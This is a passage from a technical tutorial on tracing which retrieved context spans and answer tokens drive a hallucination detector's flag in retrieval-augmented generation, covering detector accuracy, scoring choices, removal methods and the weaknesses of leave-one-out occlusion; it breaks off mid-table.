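# Finding which context spans and answer tokens drive a hallucination flag in retrieval-augmented generation

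## What a hallucination flag says, and what it means to attribute it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions from documents. A search step picks passages from a collection, and a program gives them to the model together with the question. These passages, called retrieved chunks, are often about a paragraph long, and together they form the context. Language models handle text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. At each step in writing the answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program picks one.

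A model that is given documents can still produce an answer they don't support. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) distinguishes the contextual knowledge in the prompt from the parametric knowledge stored in the model's weights during training. An answer can mix the two or misstate the contextual knowledge. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports that on one benchmark, 9.3% of GPT-4's answers contain something the context does not support, compared with 55.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model.

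Developers therefore often run a hallucination detector on the answering model's output. The detector is a second model, or a simple rule, that assigns the finished answer a number called the flag score. A higher score means a more suspect answer, and the detector raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. The flag alone gives a developer little information. One way to get more is perturbation-based attribution, which deletes or changes a piece of the context or the answer, scores the result, and credits the piece with the change in score. The meaning of that credit depends on what the score measures and which model's behaviour the developer wants to explain.

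### Grounded is not the same as true

An answer is grounded if the supplied context supports it. A hallucination, in the sense that matters for RAG, is answer content that the context does not support, whether or not it is true in the world. (Much of the literature calls grounded answers "faithful", a word that attribution researchers use for something else.)

Whether the retrieved context supports an answer is a separate question from whether the answer is true. If a restaurant's retrieved record has nothing about payment and the answer adds that the place takes credit cards, that is a hallucination even if it does take them. If a chunk is out of date and the answer repeats it accurately, the answer is false but grounded, and a detector working as intended raises no flag. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this strict definition because the details models recall from training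 are often wrong, partly because they go out of date. It also tags unsupported spans that might be true, which made up 1,928 of 14,289 spans (13.5%) overall and 25% to 37% in question answering, depending on the model. A fair number of correct flags therefore fall on statements that a user would not object to.

Ridder and colleagues avoid the overlap by building their test questions from Wikipedia facts whose references postdate 23 May 2024, later than the training data of the models they tested. The models could not have learned these facts in training, so the context was their only source for them.

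### RAGTruth and its labels

Most accuracy figures for RAG detectors are based on a dataset that Niu and colleagues built. They gave six language models from 2023 the same 2,965 inputs and collected 17,790 answers across three tasks: answering everyday questions from three web passages, describing a business from a structured record and some reviews, and summarising news. Two annotators independently marked the words in each answer that lacked support. They agreed on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans, and a third review dealt with the larger disagreements. At least one marked span appeared in 43.1% of answers, ranging from 29.1% for question answering to 68.6% for business descriptions.

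The labels divide hallucinations into conflicts with the context and baseless information, which the context doesn't support, and grade each as evident or subtle. In a subtle conflict, an answer about trademark law replaced "disparaging" with "disqualified". In an evident case of baseless information, the answer said a restaurant offered delivery when its record listed takeout. In a subtle case, the answer described a recipe's onions as cooked when the recipe did not. Baseless information was much more common than conflicts, especially in question answering.

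The distinction between conflicts and baseless information matters when deleting context and re-scoring the answer. In a conflict, the answer contradicts a clause in the context, and deleting that clause removes the contradiction. But the claim is then unsupported, so a good detector might still give it a high hallucination score. Baseless information contradicts nothing in the context, so there is no such clause to delete.

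*CORTEX* (2026) found no public RAG benchmark other than RAGTruth with human-marked spans fine enough to evaluate single tokens. RAGTruth's labels are open to dispute. The revised labels in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) differ from the originals in 1,546 cases, including 676 that the first annotators had marked as clean. The revision added 3,540 spans, most often for unsupported generalisations and numerical or logical errors, though some of these additions may also be debatable. Even trained annotators find this work hard. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained 18 annotators for a similar dataset with longer contexts, and individual accuracy reached only about 77%.

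### What detectors take in and give out

An entailment model takes two texts and scores whether the first supports the second. For hallucination detection, the first text is the context and the second is the answer or one sentence of it. A low support score becomes a high flag score.

Trained span detectors work at a finer grain. LettuceDetect, an encoder fine-tuned on RAGTruth, takes the context, question and answer in one pass and gives each answer token a probability of being unsupported. Neighbouring tokens with high probabilities form a span, and the highest probability can serve as a score for the whole answer. The newer detector in *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) instead generates the text of each unsupported span, with a category for each. This output is convenient for human readers but awkward for attribution, which needs a score that can change slightly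 when part of the context is removed.

A language model computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier trained on these vectors. Most probes use the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, so they don't work with models whose internals are inaccessible. Rathmayr and colleagues instead feed the question, context and finished answer to a second model, which generates no text. They average that model's middle-layer hidden states over the answer tokens and fit a logistic regression to these averages, using 15,090 labelled answers.

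A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted to judge whether an answer contains anything the context doesn't support. The flag score is its yes-or-no verdict or the probability it assigns to "yes". Likelihood-based scores don't require a second model. They mark an answer as suspect when the model that generated it gave its tokens low probability.

### How often a flag is wrong

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen grounded one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Rathmayr and colleagues ran several kinds of detector on the same 2,700 RAGTruth test answers, 34.9% of which were hallucinated.

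| Detector | Kind | AUROC | F1 at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (770M parameters) | entailment model | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompted | language-model judge | 0.661 | 0.239 |
| LettuceDetect-large | trained span detector | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Grounding Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | hidden-state probe | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| LettuceDetect-large and that probe, averaged | blend | 0.924 | 0.820 |

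The comparison favours the methods in the last three rows because they were fitted using RAGTruth's own training answers. The judge also used only one untuned prompt, so its score is a lower bound on what prompting that model could achieve. With the same prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 8B scored an AUROC of 0.418, which is worse than guessing.

Precision matters most to someone looking at a flag. Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, as a judge with a carefully written prompt. Its precision was 0.48 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, so more than half of the answers it flagged were ones the annotators had passed. On their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, its precision was 0.60. Specialised training helps a good deal. In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) report a 4-billion-parameter detector that reached a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 81.9% on whole answers.

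Finding the faulty words is much harder than flagging the answer. The same detector had a character-level precision of 67.3% and a recall of 59.8%. Dong and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to do the same task, and its precision was 30.7%, so about seven in ten of the characters it marked were ones the annotators had not. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better.

Judges and entailment models tend to err by flagging too much. When a language model labelled new answers to RAGTruth's prompts for *LEMON* (2026), its main error was over-flagging, and clear misses were rare. Kovács and colleagues found an extreme case in a set of answers containing computer code, half of them hallucinated. On these answers, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50, the same scores a detector would get by flagging every answer.

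Precision also depends on how often the answering model hallucinates. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 10% of grounded ones. If 35% of answers are hallucinated, about 81% of its flags are right, but if only 10% are hallucinated, the same detector is right on about 47% of its flags. Rathmayr and colleagues saw a similar drop in F1 on the two answering models with hallucination rates near 10%, where the probe fell to about 0.40 and the blend to between 0.56 and 0.58. On TRIVIA+, all six detectors that Chen and colleagues compared by context length also did worse on contexts above 5,000 characters. The judge's F1 fell from 0.71 on the shortest contexts to 0.62, and a fine-tuned model's fell from 0.73 to 0.50.

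Even a correct flag can rest on features that merely correlate with hallucination. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that RAGTruth's tasks differ so much in hallucination rate that features of the task may correlate with the label. Rathmayr and colleagues found that ranking the test answers by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664. Their probe relied little on length, since its AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881 when they compared answers of similar length, but they had not isolated other correlates.

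Attribution assigns a score to every deleted piece whether the flag is true or false, so the highest score looks like an explanation even when there is no hallucination. It helps to read the flagged answer against its context first, to check that it contains a hallucination.

### Three questions about one flag

In a RAGTruth example about ultrasound scans, the retrieved passage gives 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy as the range for good 3D pictures and 24 to 30 weeks for the best ones. The answering model's advice was to book between 20 and 32 weeks "for the best pictures", which annotators marked as an evident conflict. Suppose a detector also flags it.

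Flag attribution identifies which text in the context or answer moved the detector. For example, we can delete the clause with the 24-to-30 range, keep the answer word for word, and score again. If the flag score falls, we credit that clause for the flag. We can test the answer the same way, by changing "best" to "good" and checking whether the flag clears.

Generation attribution identifies which context influenced the answering model. It measures how the probability that the model assigns to its own words, "between 20 and 32 weeks", changes when the context changes and the words stay fixed. Deleting the 20-to-32 clause would probably lower that probability sharply, since the passage has no other source for those numbers. In this example, generation attribution identifies a different clause from the one that flag attribution identifies. Both clauses are in the same sentence, so an experimenter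 who deleted whole sentences would see the two attributions agree and miss the difference.

The model may have answered wrongly because it treated "good" and "best" as the same thing, took the first range it came to, or merged two similar statements. The hypothetical results above fit all three explanations, so distinguishing them takes further tests.

Mixing up the questions causes practical problems. Suppose a monitoring tool highlights the 24-to-30 clause as the part of the context "responsible" for the hallucination. A developer might reasonably filter out text like it, which would remove the one clause that had the right answer.

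### Contributive and corroborative attribution

The word "attribution" has a second ambiguity. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, as a citation does, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that led the model to produce it. In this framework, both use an evaluator $v$ to score a piece of output $z$ against a source $s$, and the attributions are the pairs with $v(z,s) \ge \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a cutoff. For corroboration, the evaluator tests whether $s$ entails $z$, which doesn't depend on who wrote either text. For contribution, it is a counterfactual test that requires the particular model that produced $z$.

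Worledge and colleagues had mainly training documents in mind as contributive sources. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, applied the distinction to the context and pointed out that an unsupported statement can have a contributive source and no corroborating one. This typically happens when a model misreads a passage. A search for corroboration finds no support in the ultrasound passage for the claim that the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks, but a contributive method can find the clause that supplied the numbers.

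Some hallucinations have neither kind of source. If the model added the credit cards purely from parametric knowledge, a contributive method should, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues put it, attribute the statement to no part of the context. The reverse of the misreading case can also occur, where the context supports a statement that the model would have made without it. A true flag therefore shows that the context doesn't corroborate the statement, but not whether any part of the context contributed to it.

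Flag attribution is contributive attribution applied to the detector instead of the answering model. It identifies the text that led to the flag. The two models can respond to quite different parts of the context, as they would in the ultrasound example. Attributing the flag and attributing the answer give the same result, apart from sign, when the flag score is the answering model's negative log-probability for the answer, because a deletion that lowers the log-probability then raises the flag score by the same amount.

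## Choosing the score, the text units and the way to remove them

Before deleting anything, an experimenter has to pick a number to track, divide the text into units, and decide how to take a unit out. All of these choices affect which unit ends up with the most credit. Let $F(c)$ be the flag score of an answer under its full context $c$, and let $F(c \setminus i)$ be the score of the same answer without unit $i$. The effect of unit $i$ is

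$$e_i = F(c) - F(c \setminus i).$$

A positive effect means that the unit pushes the flag score up.

### Probability or log-odds

Most detectors output a probability $p$ that the answer contains a hallucination. The log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, rank answers in the same order as $p$ but stretch the scale near 0 and 1. Suppose one deletion lowers $p$ from 0.98 to 0.90, and a deletion in another answer lowers it from 0.55 to 0.47. Both deletions lower $p$ by 0.08, but the first lowers the log-odds by 1.69 and the second by 0.32.

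Log-odds are usually better for a flagged answer, because its probability is often close to 1, where even an important change can look small. If two separate clauses each suffice to keep a detector near 0.99, deleting either one might leave it at 0.97, and both would look unimportant. In log-odds the same change is 1.12, which is much easier to notice. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use log-odds because they fit a linear model to the scores, and a linear model works better with an unbounded quantity than with one confined between 0 and 1. However, log-odds exaggerate trivial changes at the extremes. A fall from 0.9999 to 0.999, for example, is a change of 2.30. It therefore makes sense to compute effects in log-odds and then convert back to probability to see whether the flag clears.

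For a language-model judge, the equivalent number is the difference between the logits (the raw scores before conversion to probabilities) of "yes" and "no" as the next token. A judge that returns only a verdict is much less useful, because removing text shows no effect unless the verdict flips.

For some detectors, log-odds also split neatly over the answer. The probe that Rathmayr and colleagues built averages hidden states over the $T$ answer tokens, and its fitted steps collapse into a single weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$:

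$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w^\top h_t(c).$$

Deleting a context unit changes the hidden states $h_t$ but not $T$, so the unit's effect is the average of $w^\top[h_t(c) - h_t(c \setminus i)]$ over the answer tokens. Re-scoring the answer once shows how much the score changed and at which tokens. These positions are only a rough guide to where the faulty claim is, because a token's hidden state also carries information from earlier tokens. Averaging can also hide the effect of a relevant clause among small changes elsewhere, since five bad tokens in an answer of 200 make up only a fortieth of the average.

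### Scoring one span or the whole answer

A span detector such as LettuceDetect has the opposite problem when the answer's score is the maximum of its token probabilities. Suppose an answer has two unsupported spans, A and B, and deleting context units changes the highest token probability in each span as follows.

| Deleted unit | Top token in span A | Top token in span B | Maximum | Effect on the maximum |
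|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | |
| unit 1 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| unit 2 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0 |

Unit 2 has by far the largest effect on any token but gets no credit, because span B never held the maximum. Unit 1 gets only a small part of the credit it should, because the maximum moves to span B as soon as span A's score drops. Attributing the maximum explains only the top token, and only until another token overtakes it.

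The maximum is still a good score for detecting that an answer contains an error somewhere, although an explanation has to stay with one claim. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, scored each sentence of an answer by how much the context raises its likelihood under a language model. Judging an answer by its lowest-scoring sentence instead of its average raised the AUROC for whole answers from 0.736 to 0.814 on a sample of RAGTruth, and from 0.608 to 0.697 on TofuEval, a set of meeting summaries.

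The remedy is to choose the suspect span from the run with the full context, then track the mean log-odds of those same tokens in every later run. An answer with two suspect spans needs two attributions, but both can use the same runs because each run scores every token. Narrower scoring also separates hallucinated sentences from supported ones better. When Bouke ranked RAGTruth sentences by their own scores, the AUROC was 0.745, compared with 0.690 when each sentence took the score of its whole answer.

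The same applies to generation attribution. For a statement made of tokens $r_i$ to $r_j$, Cohen-Wang and colleagues track

$$p(r_i, \ldots, r_j \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1}),$$

the probability of the statement given the context $C$, the question $Q$ and the answer up to that point. Keeping the earlier words has a side effect. If the answer has already mentioned "20 to 32 weeks", the model can copy the numbers from there, and deleting them from the context will hardly change the probability of a second mention. The first mention is the one to attribute.

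### Re-scoring the same words

These scores all assume fixed-answer re-scoring, where the answer's words stay the same and only the context changes. Re-scoring needs one pass through the model and no generation, and it gives the same result each time apart from small numerical differences. The alternative is regeneration, where the answering model generates a new answer from the altered context and that answer is scored. But a new answer can differ in length, wording and claims, so its flag score can change even if the detector doesn't use the context. With random sampling, the answering model can also generate different answers from the same context. Regeneration is better kept for testing a suspected cause, by checking whether the error comes back.

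For flag attribution, the scorer has to be the deployed detector with its exact settings. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran their probes at a different numerical precision from the one used in fitting, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Their template also puts the answer last and cuts inputs over 4,096 tokens from the right, so an overlong input would lose the end of its answer. Deleting a context chunk would then restore those words, and the experimenter would credit the chunk with a change caused by the restored text. None of their RAGTruth inputs was that long, but this is worth checking in production systems with larger contexts.

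Generation attribution ideally uses the model that wrote the answer. Many commercial interfaces don't return probabilities for text that the user supplies, so experimenters often score the finished answer with a second model, a stand-in. Bouke tried six stand-ins with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, none of which had written the answers. They detected unsupported sentences about equally well, with AUROCs from 0.717 to 0.745. This is good evidence that a small stand-in is enough for detection, but not that it depends on the same passages as the answering model did, and Bouke warns that the two may differ. Attribution with a stand-in therefore shows which passages make the answer more predictable for the stand-in.

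### The sign of an effect

In flag attribution, a large positive effect marks a unit that drives the flag. Bouke's detector works the other way round, since a sentence is suspect when removing context changes little. Let $L(c)$ be the average log-probability per token of a sentence under context $c$, and $L(\varnothing)$ the same quantity with no context. The detector computes

$$\text{gap} = L(c) - L(\varnothing), \qquad F(c) = -\text{gap}.$$

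A sentence that draws on the context becomes much less likely without it, which gives a large gap and a low flag score. A sentence from the model's memory has a gap near zero and a high flag score. Putting this $F$ into the definition of an effect cancels the no-context term:

$$e_i = -\big[L(c) - L(c \setminus i)\big].$$

A passage that supports the sentence therefore gets a negative effect. If a sentence does not depend on the context, every effect is near zero, and the top-ranked passage may rank first by chance. The lack of any strong effect raised the flag, so the context contains no passage to highlight as the cause.

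| Score being attributed | Large positive effect | Large negative effect | All effects near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's flag score | the unit drives the flag | the unit holds the flag down | no single unit matters to the flag |
| Log-probability of the answer's words | the unit makes the words likelier | the unit makes the words less likely | the words may come from memory, or several units may hold the same evidence |
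| Flag score based on the likelihood gap | the unit makes the words less likely | the unit makes the words likelier | common when the sentence is unsupported |

The same clause can have a positive effect on one score and a negative effect on another. In the ultrasound example, deleting the clause with the 24-to-30 range should lower an ordinary detector's flag score, a positive effect for the clause, and raise the log-probability that a language model gives the wrong advice, a negative effect.

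Low sensitivity is an imperfect sign that a sentence is unsupported. Bouke points out that a grounded sentence can look insensitive when two chunks hold the same evidence, since deleting either one leaves the other. An unsupported sentence can also look sensitive if it is on the context's topic. The gap did worst on RAGBench, a collection of mostly short factual questions, with an AUROC of 0.603. The scorer can often answer these questions correctly from memory, so removing the context changes the likelihood of grounded answers little too. As a next step, Bouke suggests a signed version of the score to separate passages that a sentence relies on (removal lowers the sentence's likelihood) from passages that it contradicts (removal can raise it).

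The occlusion code in Inseq, an open-source library for attributing generated text, returns absolute values, so its scores don't show whether a token raises or lowers the probability of the output. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of next-token predictions differ, is also unsigned. In Bouke's tests, the two features based on it had AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.61, compared with 0.745 for the signed gap.

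### Checking that the detector uses the context

A detector can receive the context as input and still base its score mostly on the answer. *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, a 2026 audit by Magata and Shimomura, tests whether probes do this. Magata and Shimomura fed finished answers to a language model under three conditions: the answer alone, the question and answer, and the question, context and answer. They trained probes on the model's internal features in each condition and compared how well the probes separated grounded answers from hallucinated ones.

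On PHANTOM, a set of financial questions with long contexts, a probe given the context, question and answer reached an AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) of 0.97. The baseline is the AUPRC of random guessing, which is about the share of hallucinated answers in the data. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the probe's improvement over this baseline. If half of the answers were hallucinated, the baseline would be 0.50 and the answer-only probe would score about 0.88. The context and question added the rest, a small but real gain.

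The result was more extreme on a stress test where Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the hallucinated answers on request, and the answer-only probe nearly matched the full one. On TruthfulQA, where people wrote both the true and the false answers and there is no retrieved context, the answer alone was much less informative. This suggests that machine-written false answers have a recognisable wording, though the datasets also differ in other ways. Magata and Shimomura's controls with shuffled labels and hashed answers indicated that the signal came from the natural sequence of answer words and not from a leak in the pipeline.

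Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found a similar weakness in several benchmarks. Without access to any model's internals, a simple measure of word overlap between hallucinated and reference answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval and 0.89 on a set of legal questions, but it was at chance on RAGTruth. The high scores show that the two kinds of answer differ in wording, but not that a particular detector exploits the difference, since a deployed detector has no reference answer.

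Hussain and Kantarcioglu's other RAGTruth result is harder to accept, because all 22 detection methods they tried scored between 0.43 and 0.57, while Rathmayr and colleagues report 0.879 to 0.894 for their probes. One likely reason is that Hussain and Kantarcioglu had much less training data. They used 500 RAGTruth examples, a fifth of them for testing, while Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090. But RAGTruth also has shortcuts. Rathmayr and colleagues found that answer length alone gives an AUROC of 0.712 on its question-answering part.

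If a detector's score comes mainly from the answer, attribution can assign little of it to the context. But the 80.6% measures how well a probe ranks a whole dataset, so the answer's share of the score for any one flag could be higher or lower. Developers have to test the detector they are using.

To test whether a detector uses the context, a developer can take a batch of grounded answers and swap in the contexts of unrelated questions. The answers are now unsupported, so a detector that uses the context should score them much higher. For the flagged answer itself, the developer can add a sentence to the context that states the suspect claim outright, which should lower the score. If neither change has much effect, the flag probably comes from the answer's own words. Deleting the whole context of a flagged answer can mislead, because a hallucinated claim is still unsupported without context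 and a perfect detector would keep its score high.

### Tokens, sentences and chunks

Smaller units locate an effect more precisely but need more runs. Removing units one at a time from a context of 1,000 tokens, 40 sentences and 5 chunks takes 1,000 runs by token, 40 by sentence or 5 by chunk. Bouke used five chunks per context to limit computation and accepted the coarser result. The MExGen method starts with large units and divides only the important ones.

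Removing single tokens can give misleading scores, which is a more serious problem than the computation it requires. Deleting "no" from "takes no credit cards" reverses its meaning, so the new score reflects a claim the experimenter has added. Deleting "30" from "24 to 30 weeks" leaves a fragment. Many words are also easy to guess from their neighbours, so removing one may take away almost no information.

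Sentences are a reasonable default, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues mainly use them. A sentence usually holds a complete statement, and the text left after removing one still reads fairly well. But a sentence beginning "It also causes drowsiness" loses its meaning if the sentence naming the drug is removed, so the first sentence can get credit for the second one's effect. Sentences can also be too coarse, as with the two ranges in the ultrasound example. For business records like those in RAGTruth, the natural unit is a field together with its name.

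Chunks work well for deciding which retrieved passage to inspect or drop. But retrieval systems often cut documents into overlapping chunks, so a sentence deleted with one chunk may remain in the next unless every copy is removed at once. When the evidence is spread over several chunks, removing any one of them may have little effect. Bouke recommends chunk boundaries that follow the units of evidence.

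The experimenter should mark all unit boundaries once, as character positions in the original text. Otherwise a tokeniser or sentence splitter may divide the altered text differently, and scores from different runs won't refer to the same units. The question, the instructions and the markers between documents should stay in place. Hase, Xie and Bansal never removed words from the question in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), because the question tells the model how to treat the document.

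### Ways to take a unit out

| Method | What the model receives | Length and positions | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | the text without the unit | shorter, and later text moves up | mixes lost content with shifted positions |
| Attention mask | the full text, with the unit blocked from view | unchanged if the software keeps the original position numbers | needs access to the model's internals |
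| Mask token | a special symbol for each removed token | unchanged | many generative models have no such symbol |
| Zero vector | a vector of zeros for each removed token | unchanged | the model never saw such input in training |
| Placeholder | a neutral phrase such as "text removed" | unchanged only if the lengths match | the phrase can have an effect of its own |
| Replacement | other plausible words | roughly unchanged | the new words may add new claims |

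Hase and colleagues compared five of these on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained for text classification. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell. Every method removed the same tokens, so differences in accuracy had to come from the method. Accuracy fell least with attention masks and mask tokens. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa on film-review sentences, and zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on the same data. Averaging over replacement words from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

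Those results apply to short texts with random tokens missing. Deleting a whole chunk from a RAG context is less disruptive, because detectors see contexts with different numbers of passages anyway and the remaining text is still ordinary prose. Deletion is therefore a good default for chunks and, with some care, for sentences. For single tokens, an attention mask is safer if the detector supports one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the text and mention placeholders as an alternative.

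Replacement works best when the experimenter has a precise question. Changing "24 to 30 weeks" to "20 to 32 weeks" in the ultrasound passage tests whether the numbers matter while leaving the rest of the sentence intact. A language model can write replacements in bulk, as in Inseq's ReAGent method, but a plausible substitute may support or contradict the answer by accident.

### When removal makes the text unnatural

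Besides taking out content, every removal method makes the detector's input differ from its training data in other ways. The text may break off or refer to something that is no longer there. Deletion also shortens the context and shifts everything after the gap. Bouke notes that these side effects can cause part of a measured change but doesn't measure how much.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large such side effects can be with images. A network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet pictures correctly fell to 0.5% when they blanked out a random 90% of each picture. A new network that they trained on pictures with the same amount missing reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still in the pictures, and the first network failed largely because it had not been trained on pictures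 like these.

Their proposed remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes the features that an attribution method ranks highest from every training and test example, trains a new model from scratch, and measures how far accuracy falls. ROAR can compare attribution methods over a whole dataset, but it can't explain one flagged answer. The retrained model is also not the model whose behaviour was in question. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, cite the further problem that the retrained model can infer the right label from the pattern of gaps itself. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR's scores have a bias related to how blurry an attribution is.

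Hase and colleagues dispute how Hooker and colleagues frame the problem. For one trained model, they argue, the cause of a drop in the score is clear, because the experimenter removed something and the model responded. But people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data, and the response to input unlike anything in training depends heavily on accidents such as the random starting weights. Their example is a model trained to rate the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask symbol, which never occurred in training, so every attribution compares the word's score with an arbitrary number. Their account seems more useful for investigating a flag, because the detector's response to a broken passage, though real, may reveal little about how the detector treats ordinary text.

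Their solution is to train the model on altered inputs from the start. For every example in a training batch, they added a copy with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random and its label unchanged. Accuracy on normal text fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on altered text rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between removal methods almost disappeared. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports a similar result for RoBERTa, with no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets.

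F-Fidelity combines such training with a limit on removal. Zheng and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with up to a fixed share $\beta$ of their elements missing at random. To test an attribution, they remove a random part of its top-ranked elements and never exceed that share. If the attribution selects $s$ of the input's $n$ elements, the fraction removed from the selection is

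$$\alpha^+ = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{\beta n}{s}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction the experimenter would otherwise have chosen. The random gaps in training don't depend on any attribution method, so they can't leak its choices, and one fine-tuned copy serves for comparing all the methods. To check the measure, Zheng and colleagues took a good attribution method and spoiled it by known amounts. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered the true order of quality better than earlier measures did.

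These training methods don't transfer directly to a hallucination detector, because they keep the label when they remove text. That is reasonable for sentiment, since a review with gaps is still positive or negative, but a grounded answer becomes unsupported when its evidence is removed. A detector trained on such examples labeled "grounded" would learn to overlook missing evidence. The training would have to remove only passages that have no bearing on the answer, or change the label when it removes the evidence.

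Most developers can't retrain their detector, but they can keep deletions small and limit them to whole sentences or chunks. They can also compare each effect with the effect of deleting random text of the same length elsewhere in the context. If deleting a unit has no more effect than deleting random text, there is little reason to credit that unit with the flag. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) uses a similar control on video. Removing the selected content changed the scores of all six detectors far more than removing the same number of random items, although both removals altered the input by about the same amount. Another easy check is to repeat the attribution with a second removal method, such as replacing the text with a placeholder. If the ranking changes, it probably depends largely on the gap that deletion leaves.

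## Removing one unit at a time: occlusion

Occlusion, also known as leave-one-out, is the simplest way to turn these choices into an attribution:

1. Score the finished answer with its full context, which gives $F(c)$.
2. Take out unit $i$, leave everything else in place, and score the same answer again, which gives $F(c \setminus i)$.
3. Put the unit back and repeat step 2 for every other unit.
4. Credit each unit with $e_i = F(c) - F(c \setminus i)$ and rank the units, keeping the signs.

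A context with $n$ units takes $n+1$ scoring passes. The passes don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel, and nothing in the procedure is random. Every pass processes almost the whole context, so doubling the number of sentences roughly quadruples the work. For 40 sentences of 25 tokens each, the 41 passes process 40,000 tokens of context in total. For 80 such sentences, the total is 160,000.

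Each unit's effect is how far the flag score would fall if that unit were missing and everything else stayed. A developer can use this number to check whether dropping a particular chunk would clear a flag. It is less suited to finding all the text that bears on a flag, because a unit's effect depends on what else is in the context.

### Two sentences with the same evidence

In an invented example, an answer says that a bridge opened in 1932. The context has three sentences. Sentences 1 and 2 say that it opened in 1930, and sentence 3 gives its length. The flag score is 0.9 if at least one of sentences 1 and 2 is present and 0.6 otherwise, and the detector raises a flag above 0.5.

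If we remove sentence 1, sentence 2 still contradicts the answer, so the score stays at 0.9. Removing only sentence 2 or only sentence 3 doesn't change the score either. Occlusion therefore gives all three sentences an effect of zero, which doesn't distinguish the two that contradict the answer from the one about length. Effects measured in log-odds are also zero, because the score is the same.

Removing sentences 1 and 2 together lowers the score by 0.3, to 0.6. The answer is still flagged because the date is now unsupported instead of contradicted. No sentence in the context accounts for the remaining 0.6.

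Retrieval is likely to return duplicate information, because it picks passages for their similarity to the same question. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how leave-one-out fails in this case with a ten-sentence context. The question asks for the current standard dose of a painkiller and who issued it. Two sentences give the new dose, two name the medical officer responsible, and one withdraws the old dose. Leave-one-out gave the four duplicated sentences scores between −0.1 and 0.1, about the same as irrelevant sentences on hallway lights and meeting times. The sentence withdrawing the old dose, which had no duplicate, scored 1.2. Sampled Shapley values, which average a unit's contribution over many orders of adding the units, put the four duplicated sentences between 0.5 and 0.8. The scores came from a small network trained to rank supporting sentences,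 not from a hallucination detector. The example was also built to defeat leave-one-out, and on ordinary question-answering data the two methods ranked sentences almost equally well.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) reports a related weakness in generation attribution, where it tests how well deletion effects reveal where a claim in an answer came from. Across six models, leave-one-out had an AUROC of only 0.541 to 0.667, while removing the whole context reached 0.619 to 0.751. The paper's explanation is that a model can often produce the same value from its remaining sources or from memory, so the likelihood drops little whichever source the claim came from. Removing the whole context removes the remaining sources but not the model's memory, which may be why it helped only partly.

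Some evaluations also contain too few duplicates to reveal the problem. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), a study of documents read as page images, examines a procedure that finds the evidence for an answer by masking one page element at a time, then filters out ambiguous cases. The procedure kept 68% of the questions whose fact appeared only once on the page, but only 37% (11 of 30) of those whose fact had a copy. The sample is small, but a test set made this way will tend to leave out the cases where occlusion fails, which makes occlusion look more reliable than it is.

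### Two sentences that work only together

In a second invented case, the answer again says 1932, but here the context supports it. Sentence 1 says the bridge opened a year after the tunnel, sentence 2 says the tunnel opened in 1931, and sentence 3 again gives the length. Both of the first two sentences are needed to support the date, so the flag score is 0.1 when both are present and 0.7 otherwise.

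| Sentences in the context | Score when 1 and 2 repeat each other | Score when 1 and 2 work only together |
|---|---|---|
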